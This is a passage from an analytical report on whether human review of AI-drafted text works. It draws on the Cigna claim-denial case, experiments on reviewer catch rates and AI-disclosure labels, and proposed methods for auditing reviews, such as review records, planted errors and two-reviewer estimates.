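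Unlike the other causes, pressure to get through a high volume of drafts can lead reviewers to approve work they know needs checking. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, said in the Financial Times that human overseers "have many cases to review" (quoted in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). The best-documented example comes from health insurance.

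### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna signed off denials of certain medical claims in batches. Software had flagged the claims because the code for a test or procedure did not match the code for the patient's diagnosis, though no AI wrote anything in this case. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

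One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending even a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared.

Patients received letters with a doctor's signature, which worked much like a human-reviewed label. In one letter, the insurer refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, saying it was not medically necessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency, and seven months later an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with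 the state's rules.

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna says that the software only matches codes, without AI, covers about 50 tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it handles. It says that the check happens after treatment, so no patient is refused care, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match.

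The statement is partly persuasive. If a claim has the wrong code, a doctor may have little to add, and a quick denial that is easy to correct could be fair. But the 94 percent is an approval rate, and like the editor's 99 percent, it doesn't show how many of the other claims deserved payment. Appeals were unlikely to settle this, because a Cigna document found by ProPublica estimated that only 5 percent of patients would file one. The statement also doesn't explain how a doctor could review a mismatch in 1.2 seconds. Even if every denial was correct, the signature suggested that a doctor had made a medical judgement, and by the documents' figures, doctors didn't have time to make one.

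Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of duty survived because Cigna's own rules call for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

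### Better models and lower catch rates

A falling catch rate doesn't always mean that reviewers have stopped looking. Suppose they catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 20 percent of subtle ones, and that a newer model mostly gets rid of the obvious ones. For 1,000 drafts with at most one serious error each:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Left in | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
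| Older model | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| Newer model | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 55% |

The reviewers are as careful as before, but their catch rate falls because the remaining errors are harder to find. Readers still see far fewer mistakes.

Even if the reviewers now caught nothing, only 20 bad texts would reach readers. In general, once a new model's drafts contain serious errors less often than the old model's reviewed texts did, readers will see fewer serious errors even if reviewers rubber-stamp everything. Every "reviewed by our editors" label would then be false, even though the texts would be more accurate than those the editors had actually reviewed.

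This is only limited reassurance for a publisher. The table counts all serious errors equally, but a subtle one may do more damage because readers won't notice it either. The publisher would also have to measure both error rates to know it was in this position.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some of the best evidence supports making reviewers explain their decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 students in a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggested improvements from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. For example, one offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another proposed an irrelevant data source. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to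 write a brief reason.

Students who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65 percent. They weren't simply rejecting more of everything, since they accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, against 81 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All the students had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, but it evidently did little to stop those who gave no reasons from accepting flawed suggestions.

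Writing the explanations took time. Among students who didn't accept all eight suggestions, those who gave reasons took about five minutes, compared with about two for those who didn't have to. In the group that didn't have to give reasons, 31 percent accepted all eight, typically in under a minute. Many of the reasons were also uninformative, such as "worth adding", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". A newsroom that required reasons would have to read some of them, or its editors could write those without much thought too.

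Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence that this order matters is weak. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second. When the AI drafts text, answering first also defeats the purpose, since a doctor who has already written a reply doesn't need a draft. A doctor could instead note the likely diagnosis and its urgency before opening the draft, which takes seconds and might have helped with the sick child in Biro's experiment.

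*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

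Worryingly, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a linked source supported the AI's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI, but in only eight of 23 (35 percent) when they thought at least one did. Perceived support also made them more likely to accept correct advice, at 77 percent compared with 34 percent.

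These comparisons don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because a physician already inclined to agree may have read them more generously. The study also can't show how much links add, because everyone saw them. But it does suggest that a source is dangerous when it seems to support a wrong answer, like the real court cases that AI cites for points they don't support. A link helps a reviewer who opens it and checks the source against the exact claim.

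Highlighting doubtful passages showed the professional translators where to look and helped them correct somewhat more planted errors. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have done worse. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not undo the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

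Research on decision-making offers some support for forced delays. Tao and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people used AI suggestions more critically if the suggestions arrived late or only on request. A publisher could similarly disable the "approve" button for three minutes. This would rule out approvals as fast as Cigna's, but the editor could still spend the three minutes on something other than reviewing.

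Planting errors in drafts could keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, especially if reviewers learn afterwards which ones they missed. No published trial seems to have measured how many more errors reviewers catch in AI-drafted text as a result. Frequent errors are not enough on their own, since physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the errors even though they were frequent. The publisher would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before publication.

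### Whether a required reviewer can do harm

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. They assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence mostly contradicts. The requirement then reassures the public without improving the system, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool it couldn't otherwise defend. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it. Counting how often staff override the algorithm doesn't show whether oversight works, because they may be overriding correct recommendations.

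Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Policymakers have mostly not followed this advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

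The argument carries over to publishing, where a company can defend a poor drafting tool by saying that editors review everything.

One reply is that people do catch errors under the right conditions, and Green discusses some who did. The clinicians who removed most of the unsupported additions from discharge documents and the Lowell teacher who noticed wrong essay scores both had knowledge that the software lacked. Review can also be improved, as the experiment with written reasons shows. Dropping the requirement wouldn't fix a bad tool and might only remove the last check on it. These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but an organisation still has to meet Green's main demand and show that its own reviewers catch errors.

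*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which newspapers blamed on "human error". Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because their instruments misled them. A valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

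A named editor with 200 AI drafts to approve in a day is in a similar position. The editor can't check them all, but readers will know to blame the editor for mistakes because the article names the editor and not the person who set the quota.

Human reviewers do sometimes deserve the blame. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases that ChatGPT invented. The law can also hold organisations responsible. The EU fines the organisation that publishes the text, and the patients in California sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the letters. Naming a reviewer may even help by giving that person a reason to refuse to sign.

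Elish's concept applies best where the reviewer lacked the time, the sources or the authority to stop the error. If the editor with 200 drafts misses a wrong dose, whoever assigned that workload deserves most of the blame. An editor who had an hour and the original study but didn't read it has a much weaker excuse.

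## How labels change what readers trust

Readers who see an editor's name under an AI-drafted article seldom know whether the editor had two minutes or an hour to check it. They have to judge the article by its label, its content and what they already think of the publisher. Researchers have run many experiments on how AI-disclosure labels affect that judgement, but few on human-reviewed labels.

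A label can change how accurate readers think a text is (their belief in the message) without changing their trust in the outlet that published it. Studies often call both "trust", and neither measures whether the reader's judgment is correct. To find out whether a label produces calibrated trust, researchers have to show people accurate and inaccurate texts and test whether the label helps them tell the two apart.

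The label "reviewed by our editors" can benefit a publisher by making its articles seem more credible without helping readers spot the inaccurate ones. For example, it might raise readers' average credibility rating from 7 to 8 out of 10 for accurate articles and from 5 to 6 for inaccurate ones. The label could still help readers choose what to read if it reliably appeared on the better articles. If, say, 1 percent of reviewed articles and 10 percent of unreviewed ones contained a serious error, readers would have good reason to believe the reviewed ones more. They would lose that reason if publishers that skip the check used the same label.

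### Reactions to "AI-generated"

Most experiments have tested labels stating only that AI produced the text. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) describes the effects found so far on credibility and trustworthiness as predominantly negative.

In two experiments at the University of Zurich, Altay and Gilardi (2024) labelled news headlines "AI-generated". The Decoder reports that people rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether a headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two other experiments, with more than 4,000 participants, in which the same label reduced trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the stories were true or false.

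These labels failed to calibrate readers' trust, because they made people more sceptical of everything that carried the label, including true headlines written by people.

Altay and Gilardi attribute the distrust to their participants' assumption that "AI-generated" meant AI had done all the work with no human supervision. If they are right, readers might be more willing to believe a text when the publisher states that an editor checked it.

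But AI labels don't always reduce belief. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

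Reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, though the true difference could plausibly range from three points less to one point more. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Almost everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older participants, however, responded less to a message labelled as written by AI than to one labelled as written by an expert.

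The headline experiments may have produced different results because they used different materials. A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas these messages contained evidence and arguments that people could assess. The words "expert AI model" also suggest competence in a way that "AI-generated" doesn't.

Gallegos and colleagues corrected any factual errors in the messages before the experiment, so participants were reading AI text that a person had checked, though they didn't know it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label helps people notice factual errors.

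Readers can also distrust a text they believe. Prajod and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which readers found articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they rated the same articles as accurate and fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this effect. Unlike an assurance of review, a list of sources gives readers something to check, though it helps only if they open the sources.

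### "Generated", "assisted" and "influenced"

Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger tested whether softer wording on labels helps. Their study appeared in the journal *Journalism*, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. The 415 participants whose answers they analysed each read a story of about 120 words on a fashion trend, presented as either a Reuters article or a post on a marketing company's blog. A label near the headline described the story as "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

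Participants rated how believable, accurate and authentic the story was. The average was 5.03 out of 7 for the label "influenced", 4.41 for "assisted" and 3.85 for "generated". The label made no significant difference to trust in the source, which depended on who had supposedly published the story (5.21 for Reuters and 4.61 for the blog). So a label can make an article less credible without measurably reducing trust in its publisher, at least after a single article.

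A footnote defining the terms described "AI-generated" text as edited by a person. The label still received the lowest ratings, which suggests that mentioning human editing in small print doesn't cancel the effect of the word "generated". The experiment can't show how much the mention helped, since no version left it out. Every version also had an AI label, so the results don't show whether readers believe text labeled "influenced" less than unlabeled text.

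The researchers call "influenced" the best wording for keeping credibility, but they add that the word has to match what AI did. They take "influenced" to mean that a human author stayed in control, so a newsroom whose AI wrote the draft couldn't honestly use it.

The experiment also excluded 53 of the 500 people recruited because they couldn't correctly identify the AI label afterwards. Prajod and colleagues told their participants to read the label, yet six of 40 missed or skipped it in at least one session. Labels probably have less effect outside experiments, where no one tells readers to look at them.

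Readers who do notice a label may struggle to interpret it. PsyPost describes a study in which people explained what they thought a byline mentioning AI meant. Some thought AI had written most of the article and an editor had cleaned it up, while others thought a person had written it with AI's help on smaller tasks.

### Mentioning human review

Prajod and colleagues tested labels that included an assurance of human review. They recruited 40 people on and around a research campus and analysed results from the 34 who noticed the labels throughout. Everyone first read four short articles without labels. In two further sessions, 16 read articles with a one-line AI label and the other 18 read articles with a detailed one. The detailed label listed what the AI had done, gave an address for reporting errors, and stated that human editors had reviewed the final version or that a journalist had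 approved all the content.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label, including human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Asked to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The assurance of review clearly didn't raise trust much. When the detailed label described articles written mostly by AI, only four of the 18 readers would have subscribed. But trust in the outlet was the same as without a label. Trust in the article fell only for lifestyle stories, from 9.9 to 9.2, and hardly changed for political ones.

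The experiment can't isolate the effect of the sentence about review. The detailed label was also longer, and it listed the work AI had done ("initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis"), which the one-line label didn't. The assurance may have raised trust while the list of AI tasks lowered it by more. Some participants complained that the one-line label didn't assure them a person had approved the article, so they evidently valued that assurance. The session without labels also always came first, so part of the change may have come from participants growing tired or more critical over the hour.

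Readers who saw labels asked to see sources more often. In interviews, more of them said this was because they were interested in the topic than because they doubted the article. Prajod and colleagues hadn't edited the articles written mostly by AI, except to cut paragraphs for length, and participants who read the assurance had no way to find this out.

Prajod later concluded that neither short nor detailed labels achieve journalists' aim of building trust through transparency. This interpretation is based on the same 34 readers, not on a second test.

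In a larger study on real news sites, Trusting News worked with newsrooms, including inewsource and Swiss Info, that added AI disclosures to their stories and invited readers to answer a survey. A journalist had reviewed the AI-assisted content in every case, and most of the disclosures mentioned the review. According to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), 42 percent of respondents were less likely to trust a story after seeing the disclosure.

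This is discouraging for publishers that hope promising human review will remove readers' doubts. But readers chose whether to take the survey, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to take it. They also reported for themselves how the label had changed their trust, which is less reliable than comparing readers who saw the label with similar readers who didn't. Trust might have fallen further if the newsrooms hadn't mentioned human review.

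Patients seem to react similarly. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, cite experiments by Reis and colleagues (2024) in which people found medical advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it when they thought AI was involved. They rated advice attributed to a doctor and AI together as less reliable and less empathetic than the same advice attributed to a doctor alone. Some patients will probably trust a message less if a clinic labels it "drafted by AI and reviewed by your doctor", however good the review was.

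The word "human" may also add less than publishers expect. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 291 Americans saw headlines in simulated social media posts. Some posts were labeled as fact-checked by people and others by AI, and participants trusted both kinds of checker about equally. They thought AI was better at scanning large amounts of material for warning signs, and people were better at comparing evidence from several sources.

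Those posts differ from an AI-drafted article, where readers may want a human check because a machine wrote the text. But the result suggests that readers care about what a checker did as well as who did it. A label such as "Our health editor compared every dose with the official guidance" might then reassure them more than "reviewed by a human".

Researchers could measure the effect of the human-reviewed label by giving people the same AI-drafted article labelled either "Drafted by AI" or "Drafted by AI and checked by our health editor". Half of the copies under each label would contain a serious error. Comparing the two labels would show whether the assurance makes readers believe the article more. Comparing the sound and faulty copies under each label would show whether the assurance also makes readers less likely to notice the error, perhaps because they leave the checking to the editor.

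### Wanting disclosure and punishing it

WYSO also reports that 94 percent of people in Trusting News' 2024 survey wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. People can want a label and still trust the labelled story less, though researchers often call this a paradox. They may want the label to help them decide how much to trust the story, just as a buyer asks whether a used car has been in a crash and offers less if it has.

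In Prajod and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label, although it was associated with the fewest subscriptions. They liked its openness and the address it gave for reporting errors. Half of the participants said they would think well of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI, but in the experiment, trust in the outlet barely changed.

People also ask for different things depending on the question. Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI* reports that audiences are most comfortable when a person reviews the content. *Transparency is More Than a Label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) examines what citizens want to know about AI in the news, and its title suggests that a short notice isn't enough. Yet Prajod and colleagues cite research in which people trusted established news organisations to use AI responsibly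 and, for routine tasks, preferred a general policy to a notice on every article.

Some of the distrust is about AI in news in general. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Simon (2026), a co-author of the survey, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75 percent of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72 percent of those who used it for news.

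No editor checks those answers before people read them. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it, but they suggest that many people hold a newspaper to a stricter standard than a chatbot. Convenience may explain part of this. Simon found that 64 percent of users chose AI for faster and easier answers, while only 21 percent thought it gave more reliable information than other sources.

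Better articles may not remove the objection either. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) describes an experiment in which 599 people in Switzerland rated articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or written entirely by AI. As its title indicates, people's opinions of the articles' quality didn't explain whether they wanted to read AI news. If so, a publisher could convince readers that its editors had fixed every error and still not persuade them to read AI-written news.

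### True and false science posts

Lin and Zhang directly tested whether an AI label helps people tell true content from false. They had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of the Chinese social network Sina Weibo, on topics such as food safety and eye disease. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated how reliable each post was on a five-point scale. Each post appeared at random with either no label or a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

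The label lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. Without labels, people rated the true posts 0.84 points higher than the false ones. With labels, the false posts scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. In the Zurich and Darden experiments, by contrast, an AI label reduced trust in both true and false news.

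Lin and Zhang had expected the label to do the opposite. They suggest, but didn't test, that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false factual claim seem more believable, but also as cold, which makes a good explanation seem less convincing. People with more negative attitudes to AI rated the labelled true posts even lower, and on food safety the label raised their belief in false posts by less.

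The result should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it, because it comes from eight short posts with no author or publisher, and attitudes to AI in China are more favourable than in many Western countries. The label's wording may also matter, since a notice that content "was detected" as AI-generated could make readers think the platform had examined the post and found nothing else wrong with it. If so, they were treating an AI-disclosure label as a sign that someone had checked the facts.

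That possibility is worrying for human-reviewed labels, which explicitly state that someone has checked the content. Readers might believe a false claim labelled "reviewed by our medical team" even more than one under a red AI notice. Lin and Zhang suggest testing an AI label with a warning that nobody has independently verified the information. Trusting News noted a similar disclosure on the Los Angeles Times opinion pages, where readers were told that the AI content "is not reviewed by journalists before it is published". Such a notice may be more useful to readers than an assurance of review, because a publisher has little reason to print it falsely.

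### When there is no label

Labels can also affect what readers think of unlabeled content. If some posts are marked as AI-generated, people may conclude that the rest are authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this with images in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research.

In April 2025, researchers showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had real photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

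Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearer for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011), where it could be due to chance. If that pattern holds, most of the extra belief went to real photographs, but Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their study was too small to confirm this.

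There is some evidence of the same effect in text. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their results with a study by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who put fact-checking warnings on some false headlines. Belief in the flagged headlines fell, and belief in headlines without a warning rose by about a third as much. However, those labels marked claims as false and didn't mention AI.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over from images to AI-written articles. An AI-generated picture of a boxer with a flag is itself the false claim, so labelling it gives viewers a strong reason to doubt the event. But an AI-written summary of a council meeting can be accurate. Readers therefore learn less about accuracy from an AI label on text, and should infer less from its absence. They may also rely on the outlet's reputation, a cue the image experiment removed by blurring the account names.

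In the United States, the lack of a label on a newspaper article is almost no evidence that it was produced without AI. At the rates Russell and colleagues found, about 90 of every 1,000 articles involve AI, and about three of those disclose it. A missing label therefore lowers the estimated chance of AI involvement only from 9 percent to 8.7 percent.

If the EU's rules lead more publishers to label unreviewed AI text, readers may reasonably trust unlabelled articles more. Publishers that wrongly omit the label would then benefit from the honesty of others. Simon found that 24 percent of people in the nine countries had seen an AI label in the past week, which means many readers can already compare unlabelled articles with labelled content.

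### Whether publishers should drop the labels

The case for dropping AI labels rests on fairness as well as business. A newsroom that checks and labels its AI summaries may lose subscribers to one that prints unchecked AI text without a label. Readers also miss out if a label leads them to dismiss accurate articles. Altay and Gilardi's participants distrusted even human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated, so a wrong label can harm a writer who never used AI.

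Some of the loss of trust may be justified, though, because Russell and colleagues found false claims far more often in AI-flagged articles than in the others. It is therefore sensible for readers to trust AI-written news somewhat less on average, but they may be too harsh on text a competent editor has reviewed.

Readers also have reasons unrelated to errors for wanting to know about AI use. One of Prajod and colleagues' participants saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that makes most of its content with AI, because "then I can just get the news myself". The participant was judging value for money, and making the articles accurate wouldn't address that objection. A publisher that withholds the information to keep the subscription makes that decision for the reader.

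Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* acknowledges that disclosure can reduce trust but still recommends it. Publishers that hide AI use risk losing more trust if someone else reveals it, as Futurism did with CNET. None of the experiments measured that risk, because they tested readers' first reactions to a label, not their reactions to learning later that a publisher had left one out.

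Readers can have a right to know about AI use without a label for every spell-check. Almost all of Prajod and colleagues' participants accepted AI help with rephrasing and structure, and a few questioned whether such editing needed a label. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers publish rules separating uses they needn't disclose, such as grammar checks, from those they should, such as summarising or heavy rewriting. Readers could then at least know what a missing label is supposed to mean.

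For substantial uses of AI, publishers could offer a short label that expands to show more detail. Fifteen of Prajod and colleagues' participants proposed something like this, including eight of the 11 who preferred one line. The short version would state that AI drafted the article and who checked it, and the longer one could list what that person compared it with. The researchers haven't tested whether this keeps readers' trust, and many people may never open the longer version.

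Pachal (2026) argues in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse* that newsrooms need a named person readers can hold responsible more than they need a disclosure policy. A name is useful when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show readers that AI wrote the draft or, as with CNET's shared bylines, how well the editor checked it.

Whatever format publishers choose, a label's effect on trust is a poor guide to how to word it. In Merle and colleagues' experiment, replacing "generated" with "influenced" raised the credibility of the same story by more than one point on a seven-point scale. A publisher that tested labels only for trust would always choose the wording that raised it most. Testing labels on both accurate and faulty articles would show which wording helps readers tell them apart.

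## What it would take to audit a review

A reader who sees "checked by our health editor" beneath an article has only the publisher's word that the check took place. The publisher's AI policy seldom helps. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found that newsrooms' AI policies tend to call for human supervision and verification, but that few describe either concretely or include clear oversight. Some refer to "appropriate" uses of AI without defining the word.

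An outsider who wanted to test the claim would need:

1. a named reviewer who knows the subject
2. a per-item record of the claims that person checked, the sources they used and the changes they made
3. proof that the published text is the one they approved
4. a measured catch rate for that kind of reviewer and text
5. an independent auditor who publishes the results.

The later items depend on the earlier ones. An auditor has little to inspect without records, and readers can't use a catch rate for specialist editors to judge the review of an article that an intern approved.

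### The record for one article

The record should state what qualifies the reviewer to check this particular text, such as "health editor for ten years" rather than "our editorial team." If a reviewer might face harassment, the publisher can print a job title and give the name only to the auditor.

Here is a possible record for an invented 110-word article about library hours, which AI drafted from a town council's minutes.

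| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | R. Patel, local government reporter for six years |
| Time | Opened the draft at 14:02 on 1 December 2026 and approved it at 14:19 |
| Claim: councillors voted 7 to 4 for the cut | Minutes, item 6. Correct |
| Claim: weekly opening hours fall by 36 | Minutes, item 6. Wrong, because hours fall from 48 to 36. Patel changed "by 36" to "to 36" |
| Claim: the cut saves £85,000 a year | Finance report, page 3. Correct |
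| Claim: the new hours start on 4 January | Minutes, item 6. Correct |
| Claim: a councillor called the cut "regrettable" | Recording of the meeting. Nobody says this. Patel deleted the quotation |
| Missing facts | Patel read item 6 against the draft and added that the council will review the cut in June |
| Not checked | Whether the savings estimate is realistic |
| Approved text | Fingerprint 9f3a c27e |
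| Published text | Fingerprint 9f3a c27e, at 14:25 |

An outsider with the finance report can repeat this review, for example by looking for the £85,000 on page 3. The entry on missing facts shows that Patel also looked for omissions. The entry on what Patel didn't check stops the publisher from later claiming more than the review covered. The publisher should also keep the original draft for the auditor.

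A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the exact text. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so matching codes show that the article did not change between approval and publication. If a search-engine tool had rewritten the opening at 14:22, the codes would differ. EU inspectors need such evidence to apply the Commission's rule on AI changes after sign-off, but signatories of the EU Code don't have to record individual reviews.

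A dishonest publisher could still write its records the night before an inspection. To prevent this, publishers could send the auditor a single fingerprint of each day's records that evening. Any later change to a record would cause a mismatch, but the fingerprint can't prove that the record was true when Patel wrote it.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Suppose an auditor plants 60 serious errors in 60 separate drafts and the reviewers correct every one. Their miss rate (1 − catch rate) in the test is zero, but they may have been lucky. If their true miss rate is *p*, and each draft is an independent test, the chance of a perfect score is

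(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

A team that misses 5 percent of errors has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, chance of catching all 60 errors in the test, and a team with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. If a team does catch all 60, the auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 5 percent.

If a reviewer catches every planted error, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of errors planted, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty planted errors give a limit of 5 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 300.

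The rule of three works only when reviewers miss nothing. If they miss three of the 60, their measured miss rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent. The rule is also inaccurate for very small tests. One physician in Biro's experiment corrected all four bad drafts. The rule puts the upper limit on that physician's miss rate at 75 percent, while the exact calculation gives about 53 percent, so a perfect score on four drafts is compatible with missing half of all errors.

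A reviewer can also score well overall but be weak at catching one type of error. If 50 of the planted errors are wrong figures and ten are omissions, a perfect score puts the overall miss rate below about 5 percent, but the rate for omissions could be as high as 26 percent. Miss rates can differ widely between types of error, as they did for the clinicians at the children's emergency department. An auditor should plant the kinds of mistakes that the AI model makes and report a separate result for each.

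### Using two reviewers to estimate what both missed

The auditor can also estimate the catch rate from errors already in the drafts. Two reviewers separately check the same original drafts, none of which has more than one serious error. A third person then decides which of their corrections fixed serious errors. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

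Suppose Maria finds 30 errors and Tom finds 24, with 18 in common. Tom found 18 of Maria's 30, or 60 percent. If he is just as good at finding the errors she missed, then his 24 are 60 percent of all the errors in the batch, and the total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Maria and Tom found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors between them, so about four of the estimated 40 remain unfound. Maria caught about 75 percent of the errors (30 out of 40) and Tom about 60 percent. With counts this small, chance alone could plausibly put the true total anywhere from 36 to about 45.

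The bigger problem is that Tom is probably worse at finding the errors Maria missed than the ones she caught. Suppose the batch contains another 20 errors that neither of them can find, perhaps because both check figures against a press release that is wrong. They still find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, and the estimate is still 40. But the true total is now 60, so 24 errors remain instead of four, and Maria's real catch rate is 50 percent.

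The estimate will be too low even if some errors are just harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 90 percent, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 30 percent. On average, Maria and Tom find 24 each, with 18 in common, so the formula gives 24 × 24 / 18 = 32, although there are 40. Both find most of the easy errors, which increases the overlap that the formula divides by.

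Auditors can reduce this problem by having the reviewers use different methods. Maria could check each claim in the draft while Tom lists the facts in the source and looks for each one in the draft. But if she checked only names and he checked only numbers, they would find hardly any of the same errors, and the estimate would be far too high.

If both reviewers check everything, the auditor should treat the result as the minimum number of errors. Planting errors avoids this problem, but using two reviewers tests the review on real errors, so an auditor learns more by using both methods.

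### Who should run the tests

A publisher can run these tests itself, but it would be judging its own work. CNET did so in 2023 and never said how many serious errors it found. An independent auditor should choose the articles, write the planted errors and decide which mistakes are serious.

The auditor also needs a complete list of the AI-drafted texts the publisher issued, including those without a review record. Otherwise, the publisher could hand over 200 carefully reviewed articles and leave out 2,000 that nobody opened.

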